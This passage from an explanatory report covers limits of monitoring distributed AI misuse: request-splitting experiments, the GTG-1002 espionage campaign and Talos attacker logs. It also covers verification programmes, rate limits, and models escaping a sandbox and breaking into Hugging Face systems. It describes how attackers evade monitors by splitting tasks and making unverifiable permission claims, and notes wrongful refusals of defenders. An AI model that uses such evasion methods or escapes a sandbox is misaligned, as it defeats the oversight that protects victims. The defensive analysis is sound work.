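Real traffic lies between these extremes. Sun and colleagues randomly divided the harmless requests among up to 256 accounts, many times over, and allowed the monitor to block 1% of those requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how harmless requests are divided among customers, which is unrelated to how well the monitor understands code.

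The favourable extreme also requires harmless users to request the same function more than once. The bookkeeper needs email-sending code only once, so even a regular customer can be requesting a particular function for the first time. Sun and colleagues also show that repeated attempts reduce the advantage that recognisable accounts give the provider.

### Testing ten policies on 91 tasks

The researchers then tested whether actual monitors come close to these limits. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose, and ran them only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it outright, a weaker local model couldn't complete it alone, and the commercial service answered requests for the individual functions with code that worked both separately and together.

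Only 262 of the 491 tasks qualified. In the others, some of the returned code didn't work or didn't fit together, so almost half of the attempts would have failed even without a monitor. The success rates below apply only to tasks that passed this test. The final set is the 91 tasks for which every function had at least ten matched benign requests.

Language models wrote the matched requests by asking for the same functionality in harmless settings. Each request was included only if the resulting code passed the same tests as the code the attacker needed. The researchers also used 1.5 million ordinary requests and search queries, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

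A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary ones. The table shows results for the 21 tasks that the researchers kept for the main evaluation. They allowed one attempt per function and used thresholds they had set on other tasks.

| Policy | Attack success rate | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
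| Classifier based on words and letter sequences | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, reading one request | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, comparing each request with all earlier ones | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Model comparing requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Model judging a list of capabilities already supplied | 100% | 0% |
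| Matching requests to the 365 known functions | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact ledger of functions supplied to anyone | 0% | 22.34% |

Only the running summary stopped any attacks while staying within both limits, and it stopped about one in 42. Three other policies stopped slightly more attacks but blocked too many matched benign requests. For several others, the researchers found no threshold that stopped attacks within the limits, so those policies blocked nothing or almost nothing.

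The researchers gave the last policy information that no provider has, which was exactly which function each request provided. The policy recorded every function supplied to any user and blocked any request that would complete a harmful set. It stopped all attacks but denied 22.34% of the 2,167 matched benign requests, because it counted a set as complete even when its functions had gone to unrelated users. A monitor with access to the whole stream in advance could have stopped all attacks by blocking 17.12% of the same requests. The policy blocked more because it had to decide as requests arrived and couldn't plan which function to withhold.

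When the researchers kept the same exact ledger separately for each visible account, it stopped no attacks and blocked no harmless requests. A ledger organised by who actually combined the answers would have stopped every attack, also without blocking any harmless requests. All three ledgers analyse the requests without error and differ only in whose requests they group together.

The researchers repeated the test on 11 families of tasks that they had not used to build or tune the defences. Policies within both limits still let 99% to 100% of attacks succeed. Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of this. When they set the thresholds using these same tasks, which favours the defender, the best policy that blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests still let 96% of attacks succeed. Blocking up to 10% of those benign requests lowered the attack success rate to 60%, and stopping every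 attack required blocking 65% of them.

### Recognising a function and knowing who combines it

The monitors were often good at recognising what a request was for. The next table shows the AUC of five of them at distinguishing requests for one of the listed functions from ordinary requests, and at distinguishing original attack requests from matched benign ones.

| Monitor | Listed function or ordinary request | Attack or matched benign request |
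|---|---:|---:|
| Words and letter sequences | 0.986 | 0.489 |
| Grouping across accounts | 0.969 | 0.502 |
| Running summary | 0.982 | 0.533 |
| Comparison with known harmful tasks | 0.970 | 0.519 |
| List of capabilities | 0.989 | 0.542 |

Some monitors also seemed to answer the second question well at first, but the word-based classifier's AUC fell from 0.9999 to about 0.5 when the researchers removed a 162-character passage and the background text it introduced. The passage was left over from the way they had produced the matched benign requests, and it appeared at the start of every one of those requests but none of the attack requests.

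These figures aren't direct evidence about real attackers. The matched requests were rewritten versions of the attack requests, so the two groups were bound to resemble each other. In the main test, the researchers also rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, which made it nearly impossible for a monitor to favour one group. This design is reasonable if an attacker can word a request like anyone else, but the researchers assumed that and didn't test it.

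Four of the monitors were also weaker than a provider's could be. They used a model with 2 billion parameters that read at most the first 400 characters of each request, whereas the typical matched request had over 6,000. A larger model that read everything would probably recognise functions more reliably. Under role exchangeability, however, it couldn't do better than the ideal monitor in the theorem, and stopping every attack would still mean a 17.54% loss.

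### Do real groups of requests look different?

Other research has found more useful evidence in the content of requests, because the harmful and harmless traffic it studied was less closely matched. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, introduced one of the ten policies. The policy assumes that the provider has no information about users. It converts each request into two vectors, one representing the ordinary meaning of the text and the other produced by a model trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together. It blocks a request if the second vector is very similar to that of an earlier request, unless the first vector shows that the new request nearly repeats one the system has already judged.

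On its own test data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In the later experiment it blocked nothing, partly because the adapted version read only the first 64 tokens of each request, and more than half of those were the shared opening passage. But a repaired version had no usable threshold either.

The harmless requests in TwinGate's test were general questions and parts of unrelated harmless tasks, so a request close to a known harmful theme was already unusual. Requests in real misuse can stand out in the same way. One of the paper's examples splits a plan to burn down a house for the insurance into questions about wiring and fire risks. But a request for code to compress a folder has no comparable theme.

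In the original tests by Brown and colleagues, grouping similar requests across accounts also caught more simulated attacks than an ordinary monitor, and caught them earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system detected 99% of attacks within about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. They say the method works when the parts of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence to form a group, and that it does not solve distributed misuse.

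*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied model extraction, a different kind of misuse in which someone collects a model's answers through many accounts to train a copy. Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to weekly traffic made up of real WildChat conversations and tested whether the campaigns could be detected from their questions alone. In 17 weeks of data not used to design the detector, three versions of it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

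Those campaigns stood out because the accounts kept asking about the same subject. Harmless groups do this too, for example when a company tests a model from several accounts. Simulated groups of this kind set off one of the detectors in about 80% of weeks.

Khilar also proves a limit similar to Sun and colleagues' result. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a given week with probability $\pi$, and the provider accepts a false alarm rate of $\alpha$. Then no test can detect the campaign with probability above $\alpha/\pi$. If such a group appears in one week out of five and false alarms are accepted in 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

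A split programming task is harder to detect than Khilar's simulated campaigns in at least one respect, because it can involve far fewer requests. Those campaigns sent about 1,640 requests a week and made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test window. When the share was 2.5% or less, every detector was either unreliable or raised too many false alarms. Sun and colleagues' tasks required only about four functions each, so a monitor would have very little to find among millions of requests.

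### How realistic are the assumptions?

One actor can control many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic traced these accounts to the laboratories, so accounts that look separate can sometimes be linked. But a provider can count only the accounts it has linked, and there are no public figures on how many it misses.

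Partial linking may still help a lot. When Khilar gave the detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts overall. This result is optimistic because Khilar told the detector how large the campaign was and set its threshold using the test data. The theorem of Sun and colleagues covers the case where linking has failed completely for the requests in question.

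The 17.54% also doesn't describe any real service, because it depends on how many matched benign requests the researchers' procedure produced for each function, not on how often real users request that function. If one function of a harmful task is so specialised that harmless users never request it, a provider can stop the task by refusing that function, without turning any of them away. But if every function is as common as file compression, the provider would have to turn away many ordinary programmers. The evidence comes from a single preprint on synthetic security tasks, and the commercial models the researchers used in July 2026 may have changed since then.

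A provider could object that matched benign requests are a small part of its traffic. Let $\pi_{\text{cap}}$ be their share of all harmless requests. The share of harmless requests blocked overall is then

$$\pi_{\text{cap}} \times \text{matched share blocked} + (1 - \pi_{\text{cap}}) \times \text{ordinary share blocked}$$

On the 11 additional families of tasks, the exact global ledger blocked 25.5% of matched benign requests and no ordinary ones. In one of the researchers' traffic mixtures, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, so the ledger would block about 155 of every million harmless requests, which many providers would accept. In another mixture, matched requests made up 4.99% of harmless traffic, and the ledger would block about 12,700 per million.

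Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes a policy look less disruptive without making it better at telling attackers from other users. That is a good reason not to use it to compare monitors, but a weaker reason for a provider to ignore it when deciding whether to block a rare and dangerous function. The objection matters more as the list of harmful tasks grows, because a long list would eventually include functions that programmers request every day.

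### Evidence and constraints outside the theorem

A safeguard could get past the theorem's limit only by making one of its assumptions false. A longer memory, a larger judge or a classifier that reads the draft answer doesn't do this, so these tools can help a provider approach the limit but not pass it.

New evidence about who receives the answers can. It might come from verified identities, payment records or a customer's reputation. Suppose such evidence lets a monitor block an attacker's request $k$ times as often as a matched benign one. In the proof, each block of an attack request then costs only $1/k$ as many wrongful blocks, so the lower limit becomes

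$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{kB}{D}\right)$$

With 1% of matched benign requests blocked, the limit falls from 94% to 71% for $k = 5$ and to 43% for $k = 10$. It reaches zero at about $k = 17.5$. The evidence therefore has to be much stronger than anything the tested monitors found in the text, though it doesn't have to identify attackers with certainty. Collecting it also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out, since identity checks reduce privacy and exclude people who can't pass them.

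The record of an agent run can also show who combines the parts, if the agent assembles and runs the finished program where the provider can observe it.

Other safeguards limit what someone can do with an answer. The theorem assumes that the recipient can combine any function the model supplies with any other. A service could keep the upload function on its own computers and run it only on folders the customer has permission to copy. Someone who requested three such functions from three accounts could then not combine them into a program for stealing files. Few programmers would accept this for ordinary code, but it is practical for a small number of sensitive tools.

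Finally, a provider can make accounts expensive, which adds a cost that the theorem does not include. If each new account cost $50, an operation with 24,000 accounts would have to spend $1.2 million, which could change its plans. But someone who needed only four functions could request each from a separate account for a total of $200.

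## What do recorded misuse cases show, and what do providers do besides classify requests?

The theorem on unlinked requests assumes that the provider can't connect an attacker's accounts. Some real attackers have been less careful. One group sent so many requests for so long that its provider noticed, and others left their chat logs where researchers could read them.

### An espionage campaign seen by its provider

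Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

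The attackers' own software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude subagents. A task such as checking whether a password works looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results of many sessions, so the subagents could work without information about what the results were for. Honest developers divide work in much the same way when a script holds the plan and gives each agent one file. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

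The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude couldn't check this.

A filter that looked only for requests to write malware would have missed much of the campaign, because the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say in the report how long the campaign had been running before it was detected.

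### Logs from attackers' computers

In August 2026 the security research group Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on the computers of suspected attackers. The tools included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed these logs online by accident.

Talos sorted the activity into three groups: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and searching for vulnerabilities. It chose its case studies to cover the range of what it found rather than drawing them at random from a known set of users.

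Several cases involved splitting up the work. Some people spread risky tasks over several sessions and files, and one framework divided whole campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected to that framework's requests. In other cases, users claimed to own a system or to have permission to test it, and the models often accepted these claims.

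Sometimes evidence of the user's purpose appeared in the conversation, but too late. One user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. Later turns suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already supplied a basic working version, so in Shen and colleagues' terms it refused after the closure turn.

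In another case, a bulk-email operation, the model objected that sending "account update" messages to people without accounts was close to phishing. It dropped the objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the site, although the names of the address lists suggested otherwise. A longer memory would not have helped, because the model already had the relevant facts and gave too much weight to a claim it couldn't verify.

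Models sometimes refused requests that lacked proof of permission. One refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but the same user got help with attacks in other sessions after a brief claim to own the target.

The logs also contained legitimate work. One user appeared to be taking part honestly in a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays people to report security flaws. The user's instructions listed the systems in scope, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented the client to persuade the model, even though its investigators had far more text than a per-request filter would have.

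### What these cases leave out

Anthropic's report covers a campaign that the provider caught, and Talos's study covers people who carelessly exposed their logs. An attacker who avoided detection and kept their logs private would appear in neither. Neither source gives the share of misuse that goes undetected, and the number of known cases isn't enough to estimate it.

The selection also affects what Talos can conclude about refusals. Talos says that guardrails "did not provide much protection", which fairly describes many of the logs it recovered. But people who give up after one refusal leave a short log or none, so these cases probably underrepresent refusals that worked.

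Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The way GTG-1002 worked was not unique, since Anthropic found similar operations run by criminals, state-backed groups and individuals. The report describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they can't show how common such operations are.

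### Investigating and banning accounts

Providers can investigate accounts to find out which other requests belong to the same operation, when they arrived and which accounts sent them, information that a single request doesn't contain. Banning those accounts then prevents their further use, regardless of what the next request contains.

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, which ended the group's access through them, but some break-ins had already succeeded by the time it detected the attack. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group came back with new accounts or moved to another company's model, and it acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

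Bans can also affect customers who did nothing wrong. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole AI API keys, the passwords that let a company's software call a model. They used one customer's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Blocking the key would have stopped the thieves, but it would also have interrupted any of the customer's own software that used it. Knowing who owned the key would not have helped the provider work out what the requests were for.

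### Checking who is asking

In a penetration test, a security professional tries to break into a client's system to find its weaknesses. Since a criminal could send a model the same requests as the tester, providers have begun to refuse fewer requests from people and organisations they have checked.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI has since set out broader terms in its Daybreak programme, with two levels of trusted access.

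Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it. Under OpenAI's current terms, GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer security requests only for organisations approved for Red, whose staff can use it through either level. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for each such request, and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. Customers may use this access only for internal work and may not pass it on to their own customers.

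Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
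| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network connections. They must also provide evidence of their work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a similar public record must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent contract, test report or client reference. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are prohibited in every tier.

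These checks give the provider evidence about the person or organisation behind an account, which a filter can't get from a request for one function. They usually don't establish who owns the system involved in a particular request. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation to test it, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it still relies on the teams to get that approval.

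Much of the burden of verification falls on new firms and independent researchers, because they have the least paperwork. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the legal environment an organisation works in and whether someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Unless they have an exemption, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, which means that customers with the most sensitive security work give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals.

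Verification clearly changes what approved users can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
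| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused after OpenAI removed the separate filters around it. The test measured how often models complied with requests, not how many criminals the checks kept out or how many approved users misused their access.

Anthropic's misuse cases are weak evidence that tighter restrictions help. The company found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers, but attackers may also have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect their activity.

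Verification makes an account more valuable to thieves, so both companies also require stronger account security. Since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. Anthropic's programme requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. Under a seven-day limit, the thieves in the September report would have had to steal new keys instead of using one for three weeks.

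### Limiting speed and actions

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It slows large operations and gives investigators more time to notice them, but it doesn't show what the requests are for. If an attack needs 6,000 requests, it takes 50 minutes at two per second and ten hours under a limit of ten per minute. Spreading the requests over ten accounts reduces the ten hours to one.

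The same limit would slow legitimate projects. The Bun port had up to 5,792 translation assignments, and sending that many under the limit would have taken almost ten hours, even at one request each. The limit would not slow a thief who wants only four functions. GTG-1002's request rate helped show that the requests came from software rather than a person, but legitimate coding agents also work faster than people can type. The case doesn't show how much harm a lower limit would have prevented.

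Providers and customers can also restrict what an agent can do, for example by running its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to certain files, networks or other systems. Blocking network access would prevent the architects' agent from uploading their drawings to a thief, but it would also prevent the agent from making their nightly backup.

OpenAI recommends that Daybreak customers keep security work away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and specify which systems an agent may access. It also encourages them to use automatic review, which checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them. The review can block an action that is likely to be destructive, even if the instruction sounded harmless.

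These measures work best against an agent that makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, and do less to stop a malicious customer who controls the settings. In the Talos study, one operator had approved 121 types of command in advance, so the agent could run them with little interruption.

Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from one during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own assessment, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

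As part of the repairs in its research clusters, OpenAI paused model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before deciding whether it could resume. The company says meeting the new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Sharing information about attacks

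One provider may have an attacker's requests, while another company has the malicious emails and the victim has records of the break-in. Combining this evidence can show what the requests were for. It can also help victims who have no connection to the provider, as when Anthropic notified organisations affected by GTG-1002.

In one case in the September 2026 report, Anthropic found that a suspected Russian espionage group had taken control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had reported on the same technique in July. Anthropic could describe how the group had used Claude to run its operations, which would be hard to learn from a victim's device alone.

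Google also publishes a quarterly report on misuse it has disrupted. It describes how government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used AI in late 2025 for technical research, choosing targets and writing deceptive emails. Other providers can learn from such reports what to look for, but the reports don't measure how many attacks the shared information prevents. If companies also exchange details of suspicious accounts, users' private information spreads further, and a user wrongly accused by one company can face consequences at others.

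### Models outside a provider's control

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The developer has no account to ban and receives no requests to log or limit. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals or download a version with them already removed.

Talos describes one person who tried to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. A model refused to help, so the person switched to an "uncensored" one, which worked through the task quickly. The refusal delayed the attacker, but in at least one case the resulting agent still copied a database with records of over 1,300 users.

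Safeguards can remove at most the uplift, as Brown and colleagues use the term, that a model gives an attacker over the best alternative without safeguards. If an attacker could complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks with the guarded model's full help and 45% with an open model, even perfect safeguards would reduce the attacker's success rate by only 15 percentage points.

According to Axios, the hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, which suggests that many still found these more useful or convenient. But Talos collected logs from tools that mainly connect to closed models, so people who used only open ones were less likely to appear. Any advantage closed models have may also shrink, as OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

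### Why defenders need access too

If attackers can switch to an unrestricted model, limits on the most heavily guarded models may mostly hinder people who follow the rules. Cisco Talos calls this a "safety penalty". In July 2026, Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to analyse forensic data from a break-in, and the model refused. Defenders can switch models too, but they may first need their employer's approval, and a break-in leaves little time to get it. Campbell and colleagues found that models also wrongly refused requests from student defenders.

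OpenAI uses this argument to justify offering its security programme widely. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also has a commercial reason. Fortune reports that it regards selling defensive security services as a critical source of revenue. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

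There is some evidence that defenders benefit from capable models. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined the two flaws. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and reported them to Google, which has issued a fix.

But broad access creates more accounts that someone could steal or misuse, and OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks. Providers can limit these risks by leaving routine work open to everyone and verifying only users who need more access. Anthropic, for example, lets any user review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts without verification.

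The benefit to defenders also depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws that models find. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could help an attacker gain greater control of a computer. The company was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them.
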